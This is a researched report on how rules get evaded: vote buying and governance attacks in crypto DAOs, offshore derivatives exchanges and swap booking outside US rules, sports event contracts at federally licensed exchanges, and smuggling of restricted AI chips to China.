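| Joseph Schiarizzi | 26.3 | 7.0 | No |
| Pedro Breuer | 12.3 | 12.3 | No |
| Marc Zeller | 7.4 | 7.4 | No |

The purchase lifted Schiarizzi from sixth place to fourth, which would have won him a seat on a five-member committee. The committee had three seats, and he fell 14.4 million votes short.

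The purchase failed to elect anyone, but that margin makes the election look safer than it was, because other voters had changed their plans to stop him. LobbyFi made the sale public while voting was still open. SEEDgov, a group that votes on behalf of other holders, then wrote in the forum thread for Entropy's *OpCo* that the election had shifted from choosing the best candidates to strategic voting. It believed most delegates were concentrating their votes on a few people to push them past 20 million, and it limited its own support to three. Without that reaction, third place might have taken far fewer than 40.7 million votes, though nobody can tell how many fewer.

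Taking over the whole DAO would be much harder. Colebrander and Nave cite an estimate that an attacker would need about 200 million votes to pass a plainly harmful proposal over the delegates' opposition. LobbyFi had 19.3 million, a similar service called Event Horizon had about 7 million, and lenders had roughly 50 million ARB available to borrow, a little over 75 million in all. LobbyFi's team refuses to sell votes on proposals it thinks are dangerous, but that protection depends on the team's judgement. An election with a dozen candidates is an easier target than a yes-or-no proposal because opponents split their votes among the other candidates.

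### The argument over a ban

Days after the vote, the Arbitrum Foundation, which supports the network, asked the DAO's members what to do about vote buying. According to *Lobby Finance Vote-Buying on Arbitrum Raises Alarms Over DAO Security*, the foundation would not ban the practice on its own authority. Few of the delegates who replied in the forum thread *DAO Discussion* wanted an outright ban, but many wanted some limit.

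Those who wanted limits were mostly worried about legitimacy. A buyer can rent influence for a week without any lasting stake in the network, and members may stop trusting results that money could have produced. One delegate in the *DAO Discussion* thread said that if a candidate won by fewer votes than LobbyFi's bloc held, members would never know whether they had chosen the best person. Others argued that since the DAO already limited how candidates used their own votes, it should apply the same limits to votes they bought.

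The main argument against a ban was that the DAO could not enforce one. If it refused to count LobbyFi's votes, sellers could move to private deals that nobody could trace. A delegate in the *DAO Discussion* thread argued that the public market had been useful, because delegates had been able to respond only because LobbyFi announced the sale immediately. LobbyFi had also promised to post how it cast its votes, with a link to the transaction in which the buyer paid for them. Some members added that holders have a right to do what they like with their tokens, and that other blockchain projects had let people rent out votes for years.

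The enforcement argument is strong against a ban on all vote buying, since a DAO cannot see private payments, but weaker against a rule aimed at public marketplaces. Driving a market underground makes it harder to trace, but buyers and sellers also have more trouble finding each other. The price in April was so low partly because LobbyFi had already gathered 19.3 million votes in one place. The delegates' successful response also depended on LobbyFi's voluntary openness. Delegates could not respond to hidden vote buying of the Dark DAO kind, although Colebrander and Nave found no sign of it at Arbitrum.

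One group of delegates proposed capping the votes that any single voter could give a candidate. With a cap of 10 million, LobbyFi would have had to spread the rest of its bloc among other candidates, but a seller could avoid the cap by splitting its votes among several accounts. Another suggestion was to pay holders for locking up their tokens and voting or delegating responsibly. This would give them less reason to rent out their votes, though the DAO would have to keep paying them.

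The DAO abolished its limit on candidates' votes for themselves. Entropy, an advisory firm that had run the election, explained in *Updating the Code of Conduct & DAO's Procedures* that a candidate could send money to a new account and buy votes there. The rule therefore handicapped only the candidates who obeyed it. Members approved the change (Goverland's *Updating the Code of Conduct & DAO's Procedures*), and the revised code took effect for a trial period on 24 July 2025. Candidates who voted for themselves then only had to disclose it. The market in votes had not won anyone a seat in April, but it led the DAO to drop the rule within four months.

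The DAO's experiment with private voting did not help either. Entropy's *Updating the Code of Conduct & DAO Procedures to Become Living Documents* (2026) proposed making the code of conduct permanent and secret voting optional. Hiding the running total was supposed to discourage last-minute manoeuvres, but voters cast 52 per cent of voting power in the final 24 hours of secret elections, compared with 42 per cent in public ones. Entropy suspects that a new fixed voting timetable explains part of the rise. This kind of private voting could not have prevented vote selling, because the voting site publishes every vote when the election ends.

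The election rules in the 2026 proposal neither ban nor cap vote buying. Candidates may still vote for themselves. Tally, a company that was developing a scheme to pay holders who delegated their tokens, has announced that it is closing (Dennison, in *End of Arbitrum Support on Tally*). The committee's seats came up for election again in June 2026.

### Steem, Beanstalk and Compound

LobbyFi's sellers agreed to give up their votes, but in the Steem case the owners of the tokens had no say. Steem is a blockchain built around a social media site, and its token holders elect 20 "witnesses" who run the network. In February 2020 Justin Sun, founder of the rival Tron blockchain, bought Steemit, the company behind the site, along with a large stock of tokens that the company had promised not to vote with. The witnesses changed the software to freeze those tokens.

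On 2 March three exchanges, Binance, Huobi and Poloniex, used tokens their customers had deposited to vote for a new set of witnesses, who lifted the freeze. Each account could back up to 30 witnesses with its full weight, so a modest majority was enough to win every elected place. Binance's chief executive said the company had thought it was approving a routine upgrade, and Binance and Huobi withdrew their votes. Many users left for Hive, a copy of the blockchain that excluded Steemit's tokens.

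The exchanges were empty voters on a large scale, because their customers owned the tokens and bore any loss. Steem required anyone who wanted to vote to lock up tokens, which then took 13 weeks to withdraw in full. This should discourage empty voting, but a lock-up deters voters only if their own money is at stake, and here the burden fell on the customers, who had not cast the votes.

On 17 April 2022 an attacker used flash loans of about $1 billion to obtain more than two-thirds of the votes at Beanstalk, which issued a token meant to stay worth one dollar. The attacker immediately passed a proposal, presented as a donation to Ukraine, that handed over Beanstalk's funds. In a flash loan, the borrower takes out and repays the money within a single blockchain transaction. If the borrower can't repay, the whole transaction is undone, so the lender needs no security and the attacker needed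 almost no money of their own. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on DAOs by Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024), puts the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at about $76 million.

Beanstalk required a one-day wait before holders could pass an emergency proposal, so the attacker submitted one in advance. The delay gave members time to read the proposal, but votes counted as soon as someone acquired them, so it didn't stop anyone from borrowing a majority at the last second. Most DAOs now count each account's tokens at a moment before voting opens, as a company does on its record date. Tokens from a flash loan don't count under this rule because the borrower has to repay them within the same transaction. Feichtinger and colleagues warn that some DAOs leave a gap of only one block, a matter of seconds, which is long enough to block flash loans but gives honest holders no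 time to register their votes after seeing a hostile proposal.

A record date does not stop a buyer willing to hold tokens for a few days. In July 2024 a group called the Golden Boys, led by a trader known as Humpy, put Proposal 289 to the DAO that runs Compound, a lending service. The proposal would have moved 499,000 COMP tokens, worth about $24 million, from Compound's treasury into a product the group had created. It passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636, and the winning side had less than 7 per cent of all COMP.

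Members disagreed about whether this was an attack. The group had accumulated tokens and voted them openly, as the rules allowed, and presented the proposal as an investment on the DAO's behalf. Opponents pointed out that the money would go into a vault the group had designed, and that earlier versions of the plan had failed to win approval. The two sides settled before the transfer went through. The Golden Boys withdrew the proposal, and Compound's supporters agreed to develop a way to share part of the service's income with token holders.

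Compound's delay between a vote and its execution gave the losing side time to bargain but no power to cancel the proposal. Four months earlier, Feichtinger and colleagues had recorded that Compound had no guardian, a person or small group who can block a proposal that has passed. The Golden Boys could therefore ask for something in return for cancelling the proposal.

### Places where payment for votes is normal

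Selling votes is part of the business at Curve, a token exchange. Holders who lock up Curve's token for up to four years receive votes on which of the exchange's trading pools will get newly issued tokens, and longer locks earn more votes. A project that wants more people to deposit its token in a pool can pay holders to vote for that pool. Hidden Hand, a marketplace for such payments at Curve-style projects, had processed more than $35 million when Colebrander and Nave wrote, and it kept 4 per cent of the rewards that voters claimed.

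A buyer can do limited harm because these votes divide a supply of new tokens among pools. The buyer can win one pool a larger share but cannot empty a treasury. The offers are also public, and rival projects can outbid each other. Richer projects have an advantage, however, and Colebrander and Nave object that voters choose whichever pool pays best, regardless of its merits.

In the figures Feichtinger and colleagues collected, votes at Curve averaged 47 per cent of all its tokens, compared with about 5 per cent across the 26 DAOs they examined. Payment may not be the only reason for the high turnout, since people who lock up tokens for years are likely to be more committed to begin with.

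Han, Lee and Li (2026), in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance*, tested whether lock-ups are associated with faster growth in a sample of 570 DAOs. They measured growth as the weekly change in the value of users' deposits. Weekly growth was 5.6 to 7.2 percentage points higher in DAOs that gave more votes or income to holders who locked up tokens. Their model predicts this because lock-ups deter people who buy tokens just to win one vote.

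The estimate is too large to attribute to lock-ups alone, since an extra 5.6 per cent a week would multiply deposits 17 times in a year. Lock-up schemes usually pay holders extra income as well, and successful projects may be more likely to adopt them. Matching each DAO with similar ones widened the gap to between 8.4 and 9 points, but matching can't remove unmeasured differences. As at Curve, holders can still sell their votes while their tokens are locked.

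Buyers have also paid openly for votes on an ordinary proposal. In April 2022 a hacker took about $80 million from a lending service run by Tribe DAO. The members voted to compensate the victims, but a second vote narrowly reversed the decision. Olympus and Frax, two other DAOs that had together lost about $21 million, offered Tribe's token holders roughly 10 cents a token, more than $9 million in total, to support full repayment. The proposal passed in September.

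The buyers offered more than 40 per cent of what they stood to recover, whereas LobbyFi charges around 1 per cent of a beneficiary's gain. The difference is consistent with votes costing more when they are likely to affect the outcome, since Tribe's members had just split almost evenly. Colebrander and Nave credit the campaign with the result, but many members had supported repayment from the start and may have been paid for votes they would have cast anyway. The case also suggests that outside payments don't always corrupt a decision, because the buyers were victims asking the DAO to keep its original promise.

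### How few votes it takes

Most DAOs are far easier to control than Arbitrum. In many, a token carries no vote until its holder delegates it to another person or to their own account. Feichtinger and colleagues found that in six of their 26 DAOs, at least one account held more tokens than all holders together had delegated. That account's owner could have taken control by delegating those tokens to their own account. In three DAOs, a single delegate already had a majority of the delegated votes.

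Studies of other samples have found similar results. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) found that the ten largest token holders together had more than half of the voting power in 39 DAOs, or 81.3 per cent of those examined. It also found that delegation concentrates power in a few accounts, even though it lets small holders pool their votes. According to *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025), people who put forward proposals receive around 59 times more delegated votes than people who don't. Some of that gap is harmless, because holders have good reason to choose active delegates.

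Concentrated voting power also affects trading in a DAO's tokens. Cong, Rabetti, Wang and Yan (2025), in *Centralized Governance in Decentralized Organizations*, documented low turnout, highly concentrated voting power and abnormal trading around proposals, much of it by insiders. A large holder who knows how a vote will go can buy or sell before everyone else does, and may gain from a proposal that harms the DAO. Some of this trading needs no inside knowledge, since many DAOs discuss proposals on public forums before a formal vote.

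Han and colleagues found that weekly growth was 3.9 percentage points lower when token ownership was one standard deviation more concentrated. Growth was slowest when the largest holder had a medium-sized share. Such a holder needs few extra tokens to win a vote but owns too little of the DAO to lose much if the vote harms it. This pattern fits their model, although weak growth could also cause some of the concentration by driving small holders away.

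Attacks have relied on token holdings more often than on bribes. Feichtinger and colleagues collected 28 attacks and other incidents. Four involved bribery, 14 involved someone buying, borrowing or already holding enough tokens, nine exploited voters' attention or the websites they used, and nine exploited faulty code. Some incidents combined methods, so the numbers add up to more than 28.

The researchers found these incidents through news reports, audits, blog posts, tweets and conversations with experts, so the list favours attacks that somebody noticed, and there were at least four cases of bribery. But attackers may also have had little need for bribery. Where turnout is 5 per cent, buying enough tokens to win a vote can cost less than the treasury is worth, and the attacker can sell them afterwards. One open vote market, Paladin Lending, had too few tokens available for an attacker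 to win with those votes alone.

Attacks in 2026 show how low the price can be in small or neglected projects:

- In August an attacker bought about $951 of voting tokens in Term Labs, a lending project, and took roughly $8.5 million (Whale Alert's *Term Labs governance attack drains $8.5M* (2026)).
- In September someone spent $20,200 on tokens of Neutron, a blockchain that had entered maintenance mode in June, and gained control of two applications holding $9.5 million (White, in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*).
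- In October a last-minute vote gave an attacker control of the lending service Hifi Finance, and about $1 million in collateral moved (EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* (2026)).

When Feichtinger and colleagues surveyed Hifi in March 2024, it had a wait of nearly two days before voting opened and another before any proposal took effect. It had no guardian, and three accounts could outvote all the delegated tokens. If those settings were still in place in October 2026, the delays were not enough. Lido, a larger DAO, protects itself against last-minute votes with a second period in which members can only vote against a proposal or withdraw their support, though this also works only if members are watching.

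In August 2026, the exchange Binance detected a hostile proposal aimed at a DAO's $1.2 million treasury with fewer than 48 hours to go, and helped to stop it (Faridi (2026), in *Binance Security Team Intervenes to Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat*). A longer delay before proposals take effect makes it more likely that someone will notice an attack, but it also slows the DAO's response to emergencies.

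Neutron's defenders had no veto over the vote, so operators paused Neutron and then the entire Cosmos Hub, a connected blockchain, for about 24 hours. By then the attacker had escaped with $1.8 million. During the pause, they moved about 1.73 million of the Hub's tokens from the attacker's wallet to one controlled by a group of companies. This saved most of the money, but those companies had to override the ledger of a network whose users had no part in the vote.

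Indexed Finance, a small investment project, gave up on open voting after two attacks in November 2023. The first attacker bought tokens, proposed seizing the treasury, voted for the proposal and sold the tokens, all within ten hours. Members narrowly defeated the proposal. A second attacker then bought more tokens than they could outvote. But members had already opened a vote on locking the treasury away forever, and tokens bought after it opened didn't count. Faced with getting nothing, the attacker accepted about $10,000 to withdraw. The DAO then handed control of its remaining assets to a few former contributors, who could approve or refuse payments without a token vote.

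## Enforcement records of offshore exchanges and relocated derivatives

Authorities that take an offshore exchange to court can obtain staff messages, customer records and revenue figures that outside researchers never see. Since 2020 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, and the Justice Department have brought several such cases against cryptocurrency exchanges. The case files are good evidence of how the exchanges got round US rules and what their managers knew. Like other enforcement files, they leave out anyone the authorities didn't pursue.

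Some of these documents are more reliable than others. A complaint contains allegations, and the regulator chooses the most damaging messages to quote. A guilty plea is an admission, but only of facts that both sides agreed to include. Companies often settle civil cases without admitting anything, and lawyers negotiate the penalty, so its size is a poor guide to what a company earned by breaking the rule.

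Lawful avoidance of regulation rarely produces court records. American banks faced no charges when they moved much of their swaps trading beyond US rules in 2013 and 2014, so the evidence comes from market data, interviews and the regulator's rulemaking.

### Swaps without a guarantee

In an interest rate swap, one party pays a fixed rate on a sum of money and receives a variable rate. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required dealers to report their swaps and to trade the most common ones on electronic platforms open to all buyers and sellers. Congress applied the rules to foreign trading only if that trading had a "direct and significant connection" with US commerce, or an effect on it, and the CFTC had to decide which trades met that test.

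The CFTC's 2013 guidance applied US swap rules to a US bank's foreign branches. It also applied them to a foreign affiliate, a separate company in the same group, if the US parent guaranteed the affiliate's swaps. At the time, parents guaranteed virtually all such swaps, so the rules seemed likely to cover nearly all of them. But a footnote counted only explicit guarantees. A bank could delete the guarantee from its contracts, and its London affiliate could continue making the same trades with the same foreign clients outside most of the US rules.

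*U.S. Banks Book Trades Abroad to Bypass U.S. Regulation* (Levinson, 2015) reports a lawyer's estimate that the five largest US banks had changed "hundreds of thousands" of contracts by mid-2014. The effect was clearest in the interdealer market for euro interest rate swaps, where US banks' monthly volume fell from more than $1 trillion in January 2013 to $125 billion in August 2014.

The banks were trading as much as before, but their London affiliates' trades now appeared in the data as European business. If all the missing trades went to London, leakage from the US rules on how to trade swaps was close to 100 per cent. Leakage from the Dodd-Frank Act as a whole was lower, because the affiliates still had to report their trades and the Federal Reserve supervised the banks' operations worldwide.

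Regulators worried that the risk had stayed in America, because a parent that no longer guarantees its affiliate has no legal duty to rescue it but may do so anyway to protect its reputation. Clients who lose a guarantee should want a better price in return, but the prices they paid hardly changed. They may have expected the parent to pay even without a guarantee. They may also have had little choice, since JP Morgan told one hedge fund to sign the new contract or find another bank.

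Bank executives gave a different reason for the change. They said European trading platforms were refusing to deal with US banks for fear of coming under CFTC rules, and foreign clients were threatening to leave. If they were right, closing the gap would have kept some trades under US rules and sent others to foreign banks.

Accounts also differ on the banks' intent. A former bank official recalled the banks' lawyer, Edward Rosen, asking on a call in 2012 what would happen if they stopped guaranteeing the trades. Rosen told Reuters that the idea came up only after the CFTC had issued its final guidance. Either way, the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform had warned the regulator of a "truly major loophole" in a 2012 letter. The group reminded officials of that warning two years later (AFR 2014).

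The CFTC responded slowly. In May 2014 its acting chairman, Mark Wetjen, told reporters that the practice "could be perfectly legal" (Treasury & Risk's *Are Banks Evading U.S. Trading Rules* (2014)). In July the agency wrote to the five banks asking for more information (American Banker's *Bank Moves to Avoid Overseas Swap Rules Watched by Treasury*). Wetjen's successor, Timothy Massad, argued that trades that complied with the rules could still endanger the parent bank.

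In May 2016 the commission voted 2–1 for a rule with a different test, which a bank can't escape by deleting a sentence from a contract. Foreign subsidiaries whose accounts are consolidated with a US parent's generally have to follow US requirements on margin, the collateral that each side of a swap posts (Mondo Visione's *CFTC Issues Final Cross-Border Margin Rule* (2016)). But the rule applied only to swaps that don't pass through a clearing house, which stands between buyer and seller. *Double standards* had noted when the CFTC proposed the rule that the affiliates would still escape the other requirements. The EU later narrowed the gap with its own clearing requirement in 2016 and trading requirement in 2018.

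### BitMEX and Binance

BitMEX, a crypto exchange registered in Seychelles, introduced the perpetual future in 2016, a futures contract with no expiry date. Regular payments between buyers and sellers keep its price close to the underlying asset's. Customers could place bets worth up to 100 times their deposit.

BitMEX claimed to have withdrawn from the United States in 2015, but for most of the next five years anyone could open an account with just an email address. In October 2020 the CFTC sued the company and prosecutors charged its founders, Arthur Hayes, Benjamin Delo and Samuel Reed. BitMEX agreed to a $100 million civil settlement in 2021. The founders pleaded guilty in 2022 to failing to run an anti-money-laundering programme, and each paid $10 million and received probation. The company also pleaded guilty, and a judge fined it another $100 million in January 2025. President Trump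 pardoned the founders and the company two months later.

Much of BitMEX's business had moved to other offshore exchanges by then. The largest was Binance, which began offering futures in 2019. The charges cannot explain the whole shift, because BitMEX was already losing customers after a market crash in March 2020.

Binance opened in 2017 and never settled on a headquarters. In 2019 it announced that Americans could no longer use its main exchange, and a separate company opened a smaller one for them. In March 2023 the CFTC (2023) charged Binance and its founder, Changpeng Zhao, with "willful evasion" of US law.

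The complaint described weak customer checks. A pop-up asked users to confirm that they were not in the United States but did not stop them from trading, according to The Block's *CFTC's complaint against Binance seeks permanent trading and registration bans*. Binance had also published a beginner's guide to VPNs. When a business partner asked for a compliance audit, the exchange's money-laundering reporting officer told Samuel Lim, the chief compliance officer, that its location blocking inspired no confidence.

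Binance classed about 16 per cent of its accounts as American in August 2020, according to the complaint, and VPNs probably hid other American accounts. The number of accounts can also be a poor guide to where the business comes from. In October 2020 an employee told Zhao that one Chicago trading firm made up 12 per cent of the exchange's volume, and Zhao responded by making sure the firm wasn't connecting from a US internet address (Fortune's *As the crypto industry warns of offshoring, Binance represents the worst-case scenario* (2023)).

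Even the regulator's file on Binance is incomplete. Binance communicated with US customers on a messaging service that automatically deleted messages (Associated Press, 2023), so the regulator could quote only the messages that survived.

Binance pleaded guilty in November 2023 to running an unlicensed money-transmitting business, breaking sanctions and failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme. It agreed to pay $4.3 billion. Changpeng Zhao, its chief executive, resigned, paid $50 million and served four months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

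According to the CFTC's part of the settlement, Binance collected $1.35 billion in fees from US customers it served unlawfully. A company that expected to earn that much, and to pay $4.3 billion if caught, would lose money on average only if it thought its chance of being caught was above 31 per cent. This rough calculation overstates the deterrent, because part of the penalty was for sanctions offences. American traders were also worth more than the fees they paid, because they made the exchange more attractive to everyone else.

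Customers withdrew about $1 billion in the day after the plea, but Binance remained the world's largest crypto exchange over the next two years. The settlement required it to leave the American market but not to stop selling perpetual futures in other countries.

### How US authorities reached the offshore exchanges

Registration in Seychelles did little to protect BitMEX's founders. Agents arrested Reed in Massachusetts, and Delo and Hayes surrendered in the United States in 2021. Zhao lived in the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, but he flew to Seattle to plead guilty. Binance's plea agreement allowed it to keep operating outside the United States under independent monitors, while a long criminal case would have threatened its relationships with banks and business partners.

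Binance also depended on companies within reach of American regulators. In February 2023, a month before the CFTC sued, New York's financial regulator ordered Paxos, a New York company, to stop issuing the dollar-linked token that carried Binance's name.

The BitMEX case did not deter every exchange. OKX officially barred Americans but continued to serve them until at least early 2024, more than three years after the charges against BitMEX. It pleaded guilty in February 2025 and agreed to pay more than $500 million. KuCoin, another large offshore exchange, had pleaded guilty a month earlier.

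These cases over-represent exchanges with something to lose in the United States. An exchange whose founders stay abroad, whose customers pay only in crypto and whose managers don't want American investors may never appear in the record.

### Exchanges run by software

On a decentralized derivatives exchange, traders deposit tokens with a blockchain program that matches or prices their trades and pays the winners. There may be no company that holds customers' money, and the only account traders need is a crypto wallet.

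The CFTC first tested its jurisdiction over such an exchange in its case against bZeroX, a company that ran software for leveraged trading. In 2021 bZeroX handed control to a DAO, and its founders told users that this would put the business beyond regulators' reach. The next year the CFTC fined the company and its founders $250,000 and sued the DAO, which it defined as the token holders who had voted. It served the court papers through the DAO's online help box and forum. The DAO never answered, and in June 2023 a judge ordered the DAO to pay a penalty of about $644,000 and close its website.

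Closing a website stops most casual users, but the program on the blockchain can keep running, and someone else can build a new website for it. The CFTC has had more success with developers it can identify. In September 2023 it settled with three companies that had built decentralized trading software. One of them, Opyn, had blocked American internet addresses, but the CFTC found this was not enough to keep Americans out.

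These penalties did not stop the sector from growing. By mid-2025 Hyperliquid, a decentralized exchange with about a dozen staff, was handling roughly $300 billion of perpetual futures trades a month. Its website blocks American users, but its public blockchain records identify traders only by wallet, so they can't be used to count how many are American.

### Polymarket and licensing at home

Polymarket, like Kalshi, lets people trade contracts on future events. Each contract pays a dollar if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents implies about a 60 per cent chance. The company was based in New York and ran its markets on a blockchain. In January 2022 the CFTC found that it had offered more than 900 such markets without registering as an exchange. Polymarket paid $1.4 million, closed the markets that broke the rules and barred US users.

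Despite the ban on US users, Polymarket's customers traded more than $3 billion of contracts on the US presidential election in 2024, and newspapers and broadcasters quoted its prices. Nobody has a reliable figure for how much of that money came from Americans using VPNs. In November 2024 FBI agents searched the New York home of the founder, Shayne Coplan, as part of an investigation into whether the company had let Americans trade.

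Investigators dropped the case in July 2025 without charges. Days later, Polymarket announced it was buying QCEX, a small CFTC-licensed exchange, for $112 million. In November the CFTC cleared Polymarket to serve Americans through brokers, who must identify their customers. Its international site has continued separately.

American regulators did something similar with perpetual futures. In July 2025 the crypto company Coinbase began selling a version of them on its CFTC-regulated exchange, letting traders bet up to ten times their deposit. That gives Americans a lawful alternative to offshore exchanges, but traders who want to bet 50 or 100 times their deposit still have a reason to go abroad.

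Licensing reduces leakage by bringing outside activity under the rule, but it also changes the rule. Polymarket's return is a success if the aim was to let Americans trade event contracts under supervision. If the regulator wanted to keep Americans from betting on elections, it gave up, and leakage fell to zero only because the betting was now allowed. The decision also depended on who was in office. The Trump administration has strongly backed prediction markets, according to NPR's *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future* (2026).

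### Sports betting on federal exchanges

A federal licence can create a venue outside state jurisdiction. American states decide whether to allow sports betting, who may offer it and how old customers must be. Kalshi, which has held a CFTC licence since 2020, began listing contracts on sports results in January 2025, a month after a competitor. A licensed exchange can list a new contract without prior approval by certifying that the contract complies with federal law.

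New Jersey, which prohibits betting on college sports, ordered Kalshi to stop two months later. Kalshi sued, and in April 2026 a federal appeals court sided with it by two votes to one. The reasoning in the Third Circuit's *KalshiEX, LLC v. Flaherty* (2026) has two steps:

- A swap includes any contract whose payment depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". The result of a game affects sponsors, advertisers and television networks, so a contract on the result is a swap.
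- Congress gave the CFTC exclusive jurisdiction over swaps on licensed exchanges to replace a patchwork of state rules. State gambling law therefore can't prohibit them there, although it still applies to betting anywhere else.

The court was reviewing a temporary order, which required Kalshi to show only a reasonable chance of winning, so the ruling does not settle the case. *Kalshi Wins Appeal Vs. New Jersey In Biggest Prediction Market Decision Yet* quotes the dissenting judge, who called the company's approach a "performative sleight" to disguise gambling.

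New Jersey's strongest objection was that the definition is far too broad. If any bet on a game is a swap, state-licensed bookmakers are breaking federal law by selling swaps to the public outside a federal exchange. The majority replied that regulators could narrow the definition. The CFTC did so in October 2026 with a rule that excludes bets at licensed sportsbooks, and it also proposed explicitly including event contracts (Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition*). Under this approach, whether a bet on a football team counts as gambling or a swap depends on whether a bookmaker takes it or an exchange lists it.

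A bookmaker sets the odds and takes the other side of each bet, while an exchange lets customers trade with one another and sell before the game ends. The distinction is not absolute, because Kalshi sometimes takes part in the trades itself, as Vladeck notes.

Three other appeals courts have since ruled for the states:

- In August the Ninth Circuit held that trading the contracts was gambling and sided with Nevada.
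- In September the Sixth Circuit ruled unanimously for Ohio and Tennessee. It held that the contracts are not swaps and that federal law would not shield them from state gambling law anyway (Tupikova (2026), in *Sixth Circuit Rules 3-0 That Ohio and Tennessee Can Enforce Gambling Law*).
- On 17 November the Fourth Circuit refused, by two votes to one, to stop Maryland from enforcing its law. The two judges in the majority gave different reasons, and the dissenter agreed with Kalshi that the contracts are swaps (Raymond (2026), in *Kalshi loses bid to prevent Maryland from policing prediction market*).

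The same contract is now exempt from state gambling law in New Jersey and subject to it in Ohio. New Jersey has asked the Supreme Court to take the case, with support from 39 other states, according to Tupikova's *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court* (2026).

The CFTC could have prevented much of this conflict. The Dodd-Frank Act lets it prohibit event contracts that involve "gaming" if it finds them contrary to the public interest, and a 2011 rule banned such contracts without defining "gaming". The agency has used neither against sports contracts. In February 2026 it withdrew an earlier proposal to tighten the ban, according to the law firm Cahill. Its new proposal in June defined gaming (CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026)), and the commission approved a final rule on 4 December (Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event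 Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026)).

The court files do not show how much betting moved from state-licensed operators to Kalshi. Growth in Kalshi's sports trading would not show this either, because it combines trading by people who had never bet before, people who used to bet illegally and people in states where betting was already lawful. An estimate would need the betting records of the same customers before and after Kalshi entered the market.

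If Kalshi wins in the Supreme Court, a state that bans sports betting will be able to enforce the ban against bookmakers but not against federally licensed exchanges. Any limit on those exchanges would have to come from the CFTC or Congress. If the states win, Kalshi will have to get state licences or block customers in states that refuse them. State-licensed betting apps already check a customer's phone location before accepting a bet, so the exchanges could do the same. In November the CFTC was pressing the exchanges it licenses to ease their geographic restrictions (The Defiant's *Kalshi Loses Maryland Sports-Betting Appeal in Split Ruling* (2026)), the opposite of its position on Binance.

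## Court and company records of restricted AI chips that reached China

In the AI chip cases, American authorities have to work out where the goods went after leaving the factory or the country, rather than where customers were, as in the crypto exchange cases.

### US chip controls since October 2022

In October 2022 BIS began requiring a licence to sell China the chips best suited to training AI and the equipment to make them. The rule stopped Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, from selling its A100 and H100 there. But it covered only powerful chips that could also exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia made the H800, an H100 with slower connections, and lawfully sold it to Chinese customers.

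A year later BIS dropped the connection test and set a limit on total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on. The H100 and H800 both perform about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit values, so both have a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the limit of 4,800. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP below 2,400.

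The 2023 rule also required a licence for sales to any company headquartered in China, wherever the buying subsidiary was, and for exports to more than 40 other countries that might pass chips on. Singapore and Malaysia were not among them. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have extended licensing to most of the world, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May, two days before companies had to comply. Most buyers in Singapore and Malaysia could import chips without a licence for another 18 months. On 16 November 2026 BIS extended the requirement to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, except for buyers with American headquarters. The same rule limits remote access.

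The US government has meanwhile loosened the rules on direct sales to China. It blocked the H20 in April 2025, then allowed it that summer in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In January 2026 BIS agreed to consider licences case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000, which includes the H200, a version of the H100 with faster memory. The government takes 25 per cent of the value, and a seller's shipments to China can't exceed half of its sales to American customers. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200 and B300, still can't be sold to China. The AI Overwatch Act, a bill before Congress, would make that restriction law for at least 18 months.

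These changes complicate any count of smuggled chips. An H200 that reached China without a licence in 2024 arrived illegally, but an identical chip could arrive lawfully in 2026. If smuggling of H200s fell after January 2026, the looser rule might explain more of the drop than better enforcement does.

### What prosecutors allege and what defendants have admitted

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts five Justice Department prosecutions with 14 defendants. The prosecutions have led to guilty pleas, judgments, and one ruling that excluded key evidence. Four of the cases show different weaknesses in the controls.

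Prosecutors in Tampa allege that Janford Realtor bought chips for customers in China and never completed a property deal. They say that 400 A100s reached China and that agents stopped later shipments, which included 50 H200s. The weakness was that sellers did not check buyers. A seller who asked why a real estate company needed hundreds of AI chips would have had reason to refuse the order.

The alleged shipments in the Los Angeles case went to Malaysia and Singapore with paperwork that appeared valid, because neither destination required a licence at the time. The controls depended on buyers keeping the chips in those countries, and nobody had to confirm that they did.

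In the Houston case, exporters allegedly disguised goods as another brand's before they left the United States. Alan Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling, in a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s that they exported or tried to export. Customs officers rely heavily on exporters' descriptions of their own cargo and can open only a small fraction of it.

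The largest case involves Super Micro, an American company that builds Nvidia's chips into servers. The defendants are Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro; Steven Chang, who ran its Taiwanese office; and Willy Sun, a broker. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they used false documents and a pass-through company to hide that the customers were Chinese.

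Prosecutors say the group also fooled inspectors twice. In August 2025 Super Micro's own compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer's site, but these were allegedly dummies, and the real servers had allegedly gone to China. One auditor was allegedly staying with a buyer at the time. In December, the night before a visit by Commerce Department officials, Sun and others allegedly changed the serial numbers on equipment. Sun then answered the officials' questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. Both times, inspectors checked the number of machines and their labels, which doesn't establish that they were the servers Super Micro had sold.

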